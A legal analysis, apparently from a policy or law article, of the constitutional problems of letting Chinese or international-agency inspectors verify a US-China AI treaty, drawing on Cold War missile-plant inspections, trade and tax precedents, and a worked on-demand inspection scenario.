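Foreign officers may already board American fishing vessels. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, a treaty body that manages tuna, adopted a scheme in 2006 that lets members' authorised inspectors board one another's vessels on the high seas to check permits, gear and catch. China and the United States are both members, so Chinese inspectors on the commission's register could board an American tuna boat. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which the United States has joined, sets similar rules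 for other regions.

A ship on the high seas is under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. The United States consented to these boardings in advance, so the inspectors do not need the owner's agreement each time. Federal regulations require the skipper to accept the boarding. If a skipper refuses, the Fish Stocks Agreement requires the flag state to order him to submit and, if he still refuses, to suspend his authorisation to fish. The inspectors report violations to the flag state, which normally decides whether to prosecute.

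No reported decision appears to address whether these boardings violate the Fourth Amendment. The government would have a good defence, because several courts treat commercial fishing as a closely regulated industry and owners accept the rules when they apply for high-seas permits. In *United States v. Villamonte-Marquez* (1983), the Supreme Court let customs officers board a sailing boat without any suspicion, partly because Congress had authorised such boardings since 1790 and partly because a boat can easily leave before an officer obtains a warrant. Neither the history of boardings nor the mobility of boats would do much to justify inspecting an AI laboratory.

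### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The closest precedent for a rival state's inspectors at a private American company is the Soviet inspection of a rocket factory in Magna, Utah. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on inspections for a complete nuclear test ban. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In 1987 the two governments agreed to much more extensive inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

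The Americans most wanted to watch a factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk. Its workers had assembled the SS-20, a missile the treaty banned, and still assembled the permitted SS-25, which looked similar from outside. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors stay at the factory gates. The United States made no lookalike missile, but the Soviet Union received a matching right to monitor one former American production site. The Federation of American Scientists, which republishes the US government's official history of the inspections, explains that this was for reciprocity.

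The Soviets chose Hercules Plant No. 1, part of a private complex where the Hercules company had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile from 1982 until June 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, it was the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously. The Federation's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* records that the first 22 inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988 and were welcomed by the governor's representatives and local residents. The US government built them a $1.6 million housing complex, and the Soviet Union paid for it.

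Hercules was still making other rocket motors on the site, and 400 to 500 vehicles left it each week. The rules let the inspectors look for Pershing motors without learning much about the rest of the work:

| What the Soviet inspectors could do | Limit |
|---|---|
| Watch every vehicle leaving the 185-acre site | They had no right to tour the production buildings |
| Stop and inspect vehicles with cargo big enough to be a Pershing II first stage | The cargo had to exceed 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter |
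| Patrol the two-mile fence | American escorts were always present at the site |
| Use cameras, traffic lights and gate switches | The treaty listed the equipment, and US officials checked the inspectors' buildings on arrival |

Any vehicle that could carry a banned missile or its largest stage had to leave by a single road. The escorts confirmed the inspectors' measurements. General Roland Lajoie, who ran the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for the visits, told reporters that the escorts would "make sure they do what they have to, but no more". The two governments then settled many details as they gained experience. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989, covered even small matters such as the radios inspectors used on patrol. The monitoring right lasted 13 years, and Russia inherited it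 when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Portal monitoring worked because a missile stage is large and has a known size, so an inspector with a measuring tape could check for one without seeing how Hercules mixed its fuel. The article in War on the Rocks argues that AI monitoring needs a similar property, which it calls filterability: the evidence of compliance must be separable from the secrets, and the inspected side must be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. The article regards filterability as unproven for data centres.

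Gate inspections could still show how much computing power an AI data centre holds, because advanced chips arrive in heavy racks that inspectors could count going in and coming out. The inspectors would not learn how the company uses that power, but they would stay outside the part of the site that the Fourth Amendment protects most. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let federal regulators photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant but recognised that the company could expect privacy inside its covered buildings. Stopping and opening a truck is more intrusive than watching from outside, so inspectors would need the owner's consent or some other legal authority to do it.

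### How the companies came to agree

The INF Treaty bound the US government and not Hercules, so officials needed the company's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Lajoie thanked Hercules for its "cooperation" after a difficult start. The company helped plan the fence, and all its employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on security. The On-Site Inspection Agency's first detachment at Magna included contract specialists. The full legal terms are less clear, but Hercules was a defence contractor and had a strong interest in remaining one. Congress does not appear to have given officials any special power to compel access to the plant.

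The treaty's negotiators had already removed the hardest cases. Early in 1987 the United States proposed short-notice inspections almost anywhere. When the Soviet Union began to accept the idea, American intelligence agencies and defence contractors worried about Soviet visits to their buildings, and the United States narrowed its proposal. The final treaty limited short-notice visits to listed sites. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, in which President Ronald Reagan asked for the Senate's consent, described these visits as a way to check Soviet compliance while protecting American and allied forces and sensitive facilities outside the treaty.

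One listed site was General Dynamics' Convair plant in San Diego, where, according to the company, the Soviets carried out their first inspection under the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* reports that the company gave the inspectors San Diego Zoo T-shirts and swordfish but declined their request for vodka. A company manager thought this hospitality had set the tone for later visits in both countries.

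The next treaty, START, reduced long-range nuclear weapons and came into force in 1994. It kept continuous monitoring and gave Russia the right to watch Thiokol's rocket plant at Promontory, Utah. It also allowed short-notice visits to certain contractors' plants to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles there. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more sensitive long-range ones. He found that every strong nuclear verification system had followed a weaker one, and he recommends starting AI verification with a limited system that governments can expand. Starting with a limited system would also suit American law, because companies could test the limits of an inspection statute before the two countries depended on it.

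START protected inspectors more than the companies they inspected. Under the State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, inspectors had the same personal inviolability as diplomats. Resident monitors' living quarters and most of their offices were protected like an embassy and its diplomats' homes. If a company had suspected a monitor of copying its designs, the local police could not have searched his apartment. Chinese inspectors would expect similar treatment. An AI developer would therefore have little hope of recovering stolen material and would have to prevent theft at the site.

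The Pentagon paid contractors to help with inspections as part of their contracts. Liang (2010) quotes a missile-defence contract that required the contractor to support inspections under New START, the next treaty, including one visit a year to a storage building at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The government controlled the base, so it could admit the inspectors itself and pay the contractor for its time. New START did not provide for continuous monitoring of factories, and it expired in February 2026.

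The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) offered contractors specialists to assess what a visitor might learn and to suggest countermeasures. Contractors had to request the help, and any contact with a plant had to go through the part of the department that managed or paid for its contract. Companies outside the defence industry could also ask, but might have to pay. An AI developer without a defence contract would not have that link to the department.

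No reported court decision appears to arise from an INF or START inspection of a private company. The companies had agreed to the visits, the visits were narrow, and the government was one of the companies' largest customers, so the lack of decisions is weak evidence about whether the government could have forced a company to admit Soviet inspectors. Koplow's *Arms Control Inspection* (1988), written as the INF Treaty was about to take effect, concluded that some visits under discussion would need a warrant and that others would be unconstitutional however officials arranged them.

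### Carnahan's case that a foreign search is not an American one

Burrus Carnahan, an arms-control lawyer, thought Koplow was too pessimistic. In *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), he argued that the Fourth Amendment does not restrain foreign inspectors at all. The Amendment limits the US government, and he considered an inspection a foreign act even if a treaty permits it and American officials help. Koplow had written that foreign inspectors with American help "would stand precisely in the shoes of United States officials".

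Carnahan relied on cases where the United States had helped a foreign government do things the Constitution would bar American officials from doing themselves. American officials may extradite a citizen to face a trial without American safeguards. A federal prison may hold an American whom a foreign court convicted by methods that would be unconstitutional in the United States. Courts had also admitted evidence from foreign police searches at which American agents were present. Carnahan proposed that the Fourth Amendment should apply to a foreign inspection only if the United States prompted it or turned it into an American search.

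These analogies are weaker than they look. Foreign police act under the authority of their own country's law, which a Chinese inspector in California would not have, and a prisoner who serves a foreign sentence in the United States has normally asked for the transfer. *Skinner*, the railway drug-testing case, also weighs against them.

Carnahan warned that American escorts must not suggest new places to look, because that could turn the visit into a joint search. But an escort that passive would do little to meet the Appointments Clause objection. Drafters would do better to let the American official direct the search and accept that it needs a warrant. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* found it constitutional for chemical inspectors to enter by consent or warrant.

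Carnahan himself recommended a warrant procedure, to remove any remaining doubt. The Secretary of State would certify that a foreign state had asked for the inspection, that the treaty allowed it, that the United States had not prompted the request and that American officials would only keep the visit orderly. A judge would then issue an administrative warrant. He called a foreign government's request "the ultimate neutral source", because the requesting officials do not work for the executive branch. This stretches the meaning of neutral, because a foreign government that takes no orders from the White House may well pick the company whose secrets it wants. The judge should therefore ask for evidence as well as a certificate.

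His proposal on compensation would work better. It borrows from an agreement on NATO forces stationed in other members' countries. If American troops damage a German farm, the German government pays the farmer under German law, and the United States then reimburses 75% of the cost. If an AI treaty copied this rule and a developer proved that a Chinese inspector's theft had cost it $200 million, the US Treasury would pay the company in full and China would reimburse $150 million. Having to cover the other $50 million would give American officials a reason to judge claims carefully, though China might not trust them to do so.

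### Visits as the price of a benefit

Foreign officials regularly visit American companies that agree to admit them because refusing would mean losing business abroad. These visits raise far fewer constitutional problems than arms inspections because the US government does not compel the companies to admit the officials.

Under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, importers pay little or no duty on goods made mostly in North America. Mexican or Canadian customs officers may visit an American exporter's factory to check that its goods qualify, but they must first send written notice and get the exporter's written consent. If the exporter does not consent within 30 days, the importing country may deny the lower duty on those goods. The exporter can still sell them there at the ordinary rate, and nobody in the United States can punish it for refusing.

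Drug regulators have more leverage because they can close their markets completely. Rules that China issued in December 2018 let its regulator inspect foreign factories that make medicines for Chinese patients. If a factory refuses, the regulator may treat the refusal as a failed inspection and suspend imports. US law is similar. Since 2012, it has classed a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays or refuses a Food and Drug Administration inspection, so customs officers can turn the drug away at the border.

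Since 2019 European drug regulators have generally relied on American inspections of American factories, and American regulators on European inspections of European factories, under an agreement that reduces the need for visits abroad. It took effect only after each side had assessed the other's inspectors. A similar agreement with China on AI would let American officials inspect American laboratories and send their findings to Beijing. This would avoid most of the constitutional difficulties of foreign inspection, but no American agency yet has a staff of AI inspectors for China to assess.

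Tax agreements allow a milder form of foreign inspection. Many US agreements on exchanging tax information follow a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Under the model, foreign examiners may interview people and read records in the other country with the written consent of those concerned. They may also attend an examination by the host country's tax authority, which makes all the decisions.

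If the taxpayer does not consent, the Internal Revenue Service can sometimes obtain the records itself. In *United States v. Stuart* (1989), the IRS had ordered an American bank to produce its records on two Canadians, because Canada was investigating whether they had evaded Canadian tax. The Supreme Court upheld the order, even though Canada might have used the records in a criminal prosecution. An AI treaty could work the same way if Congress let an American agency demand training logs and pass on what the treaty required. The developer would have a stronger objection than the Canadians did, because the logs would be its own papers, whereas the records in *Stuart* belonged to the bank.

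American and Chinese officials have already bargained over inspections in another field, auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board must inspect the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges, and for years China refused to let it inspect auditors in China. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in Chinese companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. China signed an access agreement in August 2022, and the board's inspectors then spent weeks in Hong Kong reading the files of two audit firms. China had described the issue as one of national security, but it gave way to keep its companies trading on American exchanges.

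### When consent stops being a free choice

An exporter may feel commercial pressure to admit a Mexican customs officer, but that does not invalidate its consent under the Fourth Amendment, because the pressure comes from Mexico's control over its own border and the US Constitution does not bind Mexico. For the same reason, the visit is not a taking by the United States, and the officer uses no federal power that would require an appointment under Article II.

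Treaties complicate this, since the United States agreed to the consequences of refusal. The customs rule is easy to defend because an exporter who refuses a visit loses only the lower tariff that the agreement created. But suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that a developer must admit inspectors or lose access to a market where it was already selling. The company could argue that its own government had arranged a penalty to extract its consent. Under *Skinner*, a court might well treat the inspection as an American search.

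The federal government also keeps control over foreign inspectors. It can refuse a foreign official's visa, and it is a federal crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, with exceptions for diplomats and openly acknowledged officials. Even a willing developer could not quietly invite Chinese state inspectors without risking legal trouble for them.

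### Testing American models from Europe

The European Union uses market access to supervise American AI developers without sending inspectors to the United States. Its AI Act applies to a general-purpose model that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Before placing a model on that market, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who can receive requests from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no statutory power over developers and tests their models by agreement.

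| | European Commission | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | The AI Act, for models on the EU market | The developer's agreement |
| What it can obtain from abroad | Documents, and access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Whatever the developer offers, often a model before its release |
| If the developer refuses | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No legal penalty |
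| Effect on sales | Can restrict the model in the EU or order its withdrawal | None directly |
| Visits to American premises | Only if the developer invites it | Only if the developer invites it |

The Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can appoint outside experts to help. For a developer with worldwide sales of $20 billion, the largest fine for refusing access would be $600 million. The Commission would have to collect it from the developer's European assets and income, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. The developer could appeal to the EU's own courts, which can cancel or reduce the fine. It could also leave the European market, though this would not excuse past violations.

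The US Constitution binds the Commission no more than it binds Mexican customs, so a developer would have almost no constitutional claim against such a request. The request may extend to source code, and the developer could lose a secret and would have to rely on the EU's confidentiality rules. Its best protection is to offer the Commission controlled access to the code on the company's own machines, which the Act's reference to technical means seems to allow.

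Developers can withdraw the British institute's access at any time, but its voluntary approach has given it early access to important models. With its American counterpart, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The testers questioned them remotely to measure, for example, how much the models could help with cyberattacks. The institute announced in 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco. Its staff there need a developer's permission to enter a laboratory, like any other visitor.

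Remote evaluation would tell China much less than on-site inspection would. It shows what a particular model can do, but not whether the company is secretly training another. The EU rules depend on a product reaching the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for internal research. A government that feared a hidden training run would still want to count the chips and read the logs.

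China also has little to withhold from the companies it would most want to inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they would lose no sales there by refusing its inspectors. Google and Microsoft have more business in China, but not enough to make them open their laboratories. The United States would have to provide the incentive to consent, perhaps by offering permits for new data centres, and the Constitution would apply to that exchange.

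## How the objections differ for a foreign state and an international agency

Lawyers have raised much the same constitutional objections to inspection by a foreign state and by an international agency, but some are stronger against a state and others against an agency. The Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant in Utah worked for the Soviet government, while the inspectors who visit American chemical plants work for an organisation with 193 member states.

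Suppose Congress has passed a law requiring companies to admit the AI treaty's inspectors, and the San Francisco developer refuses its 72-hour visit. In the first version, the treaty is with China alone, and the Chinese government sends its own officials. In the second, an international agency whose members include the United States and China sends its own staff from several countries. American officials escort the team in both versions.

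| Objection | China sends the inspectors | An international agency sends them |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The treaty can fix the rules in advance, but a rival chooses the site | The choice of site may be fairer, but the agency may also change the rules |
| Appointments | No inspector is a US officer; a team formed for one visit may hold no continuing post | No inspector is a US officer; permanent staff look more like office-holders |
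| Presidential control | The president can expel inspectors and retaliate in kind | The president can expel inspectors; the United States has a vote and pays dues |
| Search | Fourth Amendment applies; a judge will probably want evidence of a breach | Fourth Amendment applies; neutral selection may be enough for a warrant |
| Property | Fifth Amendment applies; the Treasury might recover some of the cost from China | Fifth Amendment applies; the Treasury might recover some of the cost from the agency |
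| Remedy against the inspector | China decides whether to waive immunity | The agency decides whether to waive immunity |

### What stays the same

The company has the same Fourth and Fifth Amendment rights whether the inspectors come from a foreign state or an international agency, because those rights limit the American government, and in either case an American statute requires the company to admit the inspectors. An agency's good reputation cannot replace a warrant, and a camera that the treaty requires on the company's wall may be a taking regardless of who watches the footage.

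A judge may want different evidence for an agency's inspection than for a foreign state's, because an agency can select companies by a neutral method, while China would probably act on suspicion. If one member gave an agency intelligence, the agency could compare it with other reports before asking for a visit, which might help persuade the judge. The agency's involvement would add nothing if it only passed on the member's complaint.

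The company also receives the same compensation in either case, but the cost to the United States could differ. If the treaty shared costs as NATO members do for damage by visiting troops, the United States would pay $50 million for a $200 million theft by a Chinese inspector, and China would owe the other $150 million. If an agency owed that $150 million instead and the United States supplied 22% of its budget, Americans would bear another $33 million, for a total of $83 million. The agency's debt would be easier to collect, however, because the United States could deduct it from its dues.

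### The argument that an agency is worse

Yoo observes that smaller countries cannot verify an agreement by themselves, so a treaty with many members needs a neutral body. Its independence from any one government makes its inspectors credible abroad, but it also means that American voters cannot hold them accountable. Voters cannot hold Chinese officials accountable either, so this alone does not make an agency worse than a foreign state.

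McGinnis also argues that several governments with different aims supervise a common agency less well than one government supervises its own staff. He adds that people who work in international institutions are likely to favour a wider role for them. He acknowledges the counterargument that a body with many different members is harder for one interest group to capture, as James Madison thought a large republic would be. But he suspects that ideological groups face fewer constraints in institutions that the public cannot easily watch.

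The strongest objection to an agency is that it can have the power to make rules. Under the November 2025 draft AI agreement, the head of the technical body could immediately change computing thresholds, the size of the clusters it monitors and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the executive council extended it. If such a change had direct force in American law, one international official could make a company subject to inspection for a month. A treaty with China alone need not create such an official, and any change to its terms would require American agreement. Drafters could largely remove this difference by fixing the thresholds in the treaty and limiting the agency to collecting facts.

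Discretion over inspections is a weaker ground for objecting to an international agency in particular, because a foreign state may have just as much. A Chinese ministry that could choose any 20 American sites to inspect each year would face no more legal limits than an agency with the same power, and it would have less reason to be fair.

An international agency can also be held to account to some extent. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency. It accused him of mismanagement, while he said that Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty. A special conference of the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international tribunal for staff disputes ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation. The United States can therefore get rid of an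 agency's head, but only by persuading other governments. The president, by contrast, can dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission with a letter, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* a court would look for that kind of control.

### The argument that a rival state is worse

An international agency's staff owe their loyalty to the agency. The United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and the chemical weapons treaty has a similar rule. A Chinese official, however, must report to Beijing, and even diplomats may lawfully collect information about the United States and send it home. A Chinese inspector who noticed a research method unrelated to the inspection in a San Francisco laboratory would have strong reason to describe it to his superiors.

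International employment reduces this danger but does not remove it. In 1978 the FBI arrested three Soviet citizens in New Jersey for trying to buy secrets about submarine warfare from an American naval officer. Two of them, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, worked for the United Nations Secretariat. A Chinese citizen who worked for an AI agency would also have reason to fear pressure from home, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to assist state intelligence work.

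The United States has misused an agency too. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. Many of the inspectors were experts on loan from their governments, which paid their salaries. When the Security Council replaced the inspection body that year, it required the new body's staff to be UN employees. China would remember this if Washington proposed lending American experts to an AI agency.

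The Constitution does not treat a rival's officials as a separate category. The Appointments Clause depends on who appointed an inspector and what authority he has, so a Chinese intelligence officer and a Swiss engineer from an agency raise the same appointments question. Loyalty is relevant to other objections. A judge deciding whether a search is reasonable could allow a Chinese team to see less than a team of mixed nationality. A court might also give more weight to *Carter Coal*'s concern about adverse interests when the inspector is China rather than an agency. In practice, a rival's inspectors are probably more dangerous to the company, while an agency with broad powers is more vulnerable to a structural constitutional claim.

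### Reciprocity as a form of control

Under a treaty between only the United States and China, each country would inspect the other's laboratories. If China abused its access, the president could quickly stop its visits, because the Secretary of State can revoke a foreign official's visa at any time. In June 2023, after Russia had refused to let inspections resume under New START, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sending Russia some of the information that the treaty required.

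A government lawyer could argue that the power to expel an inspector amounts to presidential control, since the president's main constitutional tool over subordinates is dismissal and expulsion has a similar effect. McGinnis calls the power to leave a treaty "a blunderbuss rather than a scalpel", but revoking one inspector's visa is much more precise. The threat of expulsion also deters misconduct, since China would want to keep its own access.

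The argument has two weaknesses. Expelling an inspector does not let the president choose a replacement or tell an inspector which files to leave alone. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the case about the accounting board, the Supreme Court also rejected the idea that power over a body as a whole could replace power over its members. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the supervisors could not freely control the members if they had to "destroy the Board in order to fix it". Suspending inspections has the same defect, because it would end American visits to Chinese laboratories along with the abuse. A president might tolerate one stolen method to keep those visits, so reciprocity protects the United States better than it protects the company.

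In 1799 the outnumbered American members of the Jay Treaty's debts commission in Philadelphia walked out to stop rulings they considered unjust. Britain retaliated by suspending a second commission in London, which was hearing American claims over captured ships. The London commission resumed its work in 1802, when the United States agreed to pay £600,000 to settle the debts. Walking out had given the American government some control over a foreign majority, but it had also delayed payment to American shipowners.

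Reciprocity also depends on the two governments being able to discuss a small complaint before it grows. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Washington and Beijing had discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents but had not put it into operation by mid-November, and still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Without a lower-level body, a dispute over one inspector's questions would have to go to cabinet ministers. The 1987 missile treaty created a Special Verification Commission for such disputes, and an AI treaty would need something similar.

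No court appears to have treated the power to retaliate as a substitute for appointment or supervision. That power would probably help the government show that an inspection scheme was reasonable, but an American official would still need authority over each visit.

### Votes, dues and membership

An agency has no laboratories of its own, so the United States could not retaliate in kind, and American influence depends on the agency's rules. If every decision needed American consent, the president could block an inspection before it began, which would protect the company better than retaliating after the harm. But a veto could not make the agency act. Under the 2025 draft, for example, the executive council could recall the head of the technical body only by consensus, so China could keep in office someone the United States wanted to dismiss.

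The United States would have one vote on a ten-member council that decided by majority, and would need five others to win. It could still withhold its dues, as the Senate threatened to do if chemical inspectors leaked company secrets. But withholding dues punishes the whole agency for one employee's conduct, the fault the Court found in *Free Enterprise Fund*.

The United States can also leave an agency, sometimes sooner than it could leave a treaty with one rival. The chemical weapons treaty requires 90 days' notice, whereas the 1987 missile treaty required six months. Leaving the World Health Organization took from January 2025 to January 2026 because Congress had required a year's notice as a condition of joining. For both kinds of treaty, the law that admits inspectors could end their access when the president gives notice, so that companies would not have to admit them during the notice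 period.

The United States would have the most influence in an agency made up of friendly countries. In November 2026 it and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, in which they pledged to work together against the theft of sensitive technology. Inspectors from that group would worry American developers less than Chinese inspectors would. But China is not a member, and according to VOA its foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field. The main reason for Americans to accept inspections is to verify what Chinese laboratories are doing, and an agency without China could not do that.

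### Statutes that distinguish states from agencies

Federal law already treats the two kinds of inspector differently. Section 951 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires agents of a foreign government to notify the Attorney General, with a maximum sentence of ten years for failing to do so. It defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate in the country "subject to the direction or control of a foreign government or official". In December 2024, Chen Jinping pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an illegal agent of China, after helping to run an undeclared Chinese police outpost in Manhattan.

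The section exempts diplomats and openly acknowledged officials, along with their staff who are not US citizens. Chinese inspectors whose names Beijing had openly given to the State Department should therefore be exempt. An American engineer they hired as an assistant would not qualify as exempt staff, although a separate exemption for lawful commercial transactions might cover him. The definition does not mention international organisations, so agency employees who take orders only from the agency need not notify the Attorney General. An employee who also secretly took orders from Beijing would fall under the definition. The section restricts foreign inspectors but gives them no right to enter a building, even if they notify the Attorney General.

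Congress has gone further with the International Criminal Court. Section 7423 of Title 22, part of a 2002 law to protect American soldiers and officials, forbids any agent of the court to conduct "any investigative activity" in the United States for its proceedings. The ban has no exception for willing witnesses or companies. Congress relaxed some of the surrounding restrictions in 2022 so that the government could help the court investigate crimes in Ukraine.

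Section 7423 bans cooperation with the International Criminal Court, which the United States has never joined, and would not apply to an AI agency. It is still useful evidence of what Congress objects to, because it exempts cooperation with temporary war crimes tribunals that the UN Security Council creates, and the United States has a veto there. Members of Congress could well ask whether an AI agency resembled the tribunals or the court, and an American veto over the agency would help its supporters argue that it resembled the tribunals. Congress could also reuse the ban's wording to keep out an agency it did not trust.

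Foreign diplomats and the staff of international organisations get immunity under different laws. A diplomat has full immunity from criminal prosecution under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, but the host country can expel him at any time without giving reasons. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives an organisation's ordinary staff much less, covering only what they do "in their official capacity". It applies only if the United States participates in the organisation and the president has designated it by executive order, as President Bill Clinton did for the OPCW in 1997. The president can withdraw an organisation's privileges if it abuses them, and the Secretary of State can end an individual's by declaring that his presence is no longer desirable.

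In the 1978 spying case, a court ruled that two UN employees, Enger and Chernyayev, had no immunity because espionage was not part of their UN duties, and a jury convicted them. But the third man, Vladimir Zinyakin, had diplomatic immunity as an attaché at the Soviet mission to the UN, and he went home without a trial. The United States later exchanged Enger and Chernyayev for five Soviet dissidents.

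A treaty can make an agency's inspectors harder to prosecute. The chemical weapons treaty gives inspectors much of the protection that diplomats have, so an American prosecutor could not charge one with theft unless the head of the OPCW, the agency that carries out the treaty, waived the inspector's immunity. An agency's head might waive immunity to protect the agency's reputation, while China would be unlikely to hand over an official who had stolen secrets for China. Drafters could keep the 1945 Act's narrower immunity for agency inspectors and state that copying a company's files is never an official act.

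Other laws also favour international agencies over foreign states, but less strongly. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with ten for ordinary theft of trade secrets. The Commerce Department's export rules contain licence exceptions for the International Atomic Energy Agency and for chemical weapons inspections, but showing controlled technology to a Chinese official in San Francisco counts as exporting it to China. An AI statute would need its own exception whether the inspector came from a foreign state or an international agency.

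### Joint teams and borrowed inspectors

Some designs combine the two models. In a joint team, American and Chinese officials would visit laboratories in both countries together and write a single report. If the team needed its American leader's agreement for each step in an American laboratory, the inspection would be legally close to a purely American one, though the Chinese members could still learn trade secrets. A deadlock should go back to the two governments, because giving a neutral chairman the tie-breaking vote would let someone outside American control make decisions about the search.

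Argentina and Brazil have used a joint agency to check each other's nuclear sites since 1991. Two members from each country run it. It borrows most of its inspectors from the two national nuclear authorities for particular missions and sends them to sites in the other country. A similar US-Chinese body for AI would give the United States an equal say in every rule, and inspectors on loan for one visit would be easier to defend under the Appointments Clause than permanent staff. But the inspectors entering American laboratories would still be Chinese officials who would return to their own government afterwards.

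The third design gives foreign officials temporary American authority. Smugglers on the Great Lakes and along the coasts used to escape by crossing the border because the police chasing them had no powers on the other side. Under a 2009 agreement known as Shiprider, American and Canadian officers share boats and can enforce the law on both sides. Each government trains and designates the other's officers, and an officer from the country whose waters the boat is in directs the operation. Federal customs law already allowed this because it defines customs officers to include foreign law enforcement officers whom the responsible department designates.

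Shiprider meets the constitutional objections unusually well. A Canadian officer in American waters is designated by the United States, exercises US authority under an American superior, and must comply with the Fourth Amendment when conducting a search. No court appears to have ruled in a reported decision on whether the arrangement satisfies the Appointments Clause, but a cabinet secretary may appoint inferior officers, so a formal designation signed by the secretary would be a sound basis for the officer's authority.

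The arrangement between Canada and the United States, in which visiting officers work under the host country's direction, would be much harder to use with China. Canadian and American officers are looking for the same smugglers, and each country trusts the other's courts. Chinese inspectors would be checking on the United States itself, and Beijing would have little confidence in a report they prepared under American orders. American inspectors in China would have to accept Chinese direction in return.

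Cross-designation also raises a constitutional problem. Article I forbids anyone who holds an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States to accept pay from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. A Chinese inspector with an American appointment would still draw a salary from Beijing. The clause would probably not affect an international agency's staff, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2001 that the World Bank, to which the United States belongs, is not a foreign state for this purpose. Congress could remove the problem for foreign officials by consenting in the inspection statute.

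## An on-demand inspection of an AI laboratory, step by step

Suppose the United States and China have a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations unless both governments approve them first. Chinese intelligence suspects that the San Francisco developer is secretly carrying out such a run on 20,000 H100 chips rented in another firm's data centre in Texas. China asks the United States to let Chinese inspectors into the developer's building and the data centre within 72 hours, and the developer refuses.

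The Senate has consented to the treaty, and Congress has passed a law to implement it. If that law simply ordered companies to admit Chinese inspectors, the developer would have good arguments in court. A law more likely to survive would leave every decision that binds the developer to an American official or judge. The cost is that China would learn less, or learn it later:

| Step | Objection it meets | Borrowed from | What China loses |
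|---|---|---|---|
| A US agency reviews the request | Delegation to a foreign state | State Department approval of chemical inspections | Certainty that the visit will happen |
| The owner consents or a judge issues a warrant | Unreasonable search | The chemical and nuclear inspection acts | Surprise, and some secrecy for its intelligence |
| US officers control the entry | Appointments and presidential control | Shiprider patrols with Canada | Freedom to follow an unexpected lead |
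| Inspectors work under managed access | Taking of trade secrets | Missile-plant inspections and patent lawsuits | Sight of research outside the request |
| Inspectors write a factual report | Foreign judgment on a private company | Chemical inspection reports | Copies of the evidence |
| US authorities decide what follows | Penalties without an American court | Prosecution under the chemical weapons act | Power to stop the run itself |

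### Before anyone enters

China sends its request to the Commerce Department. The request must identify the site, the limit China thinks the developer has broken, and the evidence. A Senate-confirmed official has 12 hours to approve, narrow or refuse it in writing. The official may refuse if the treaty does not cover the suspected activity, or if inspectors could not check it without seeing military work.

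A developer can delete the logs of a training run within minutes and switch the chips to running an ordinary chatbot, so evidence can disappear before an agency has reviewed an inspection request. The developer cannot rush to finish the run before inspectors arrive, however. If each chip runs at half its top speed, 20,000 H100s need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and they can complete only 2.6% of that in 72 hours.

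Other evidence is harder to destroy. The chips would draw about 28 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, and the electricity company would have months of bills. The data centre's owner would know which chips it had rented out and for how long. According to the essay in AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so a developer that deleted one log might leave traces elsewhere. The bills and rental records cannot prove that the chips were training a model, but they can reveal a large amount of unexplained computing.

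The law should therefore let a Commerce official order both companies to preserve their records as soon as the request arrives. An American official should sign this order, even if that takes ten minutes, because a duty that began automatically when Beijing sent its request would give that request direct legal force in California.

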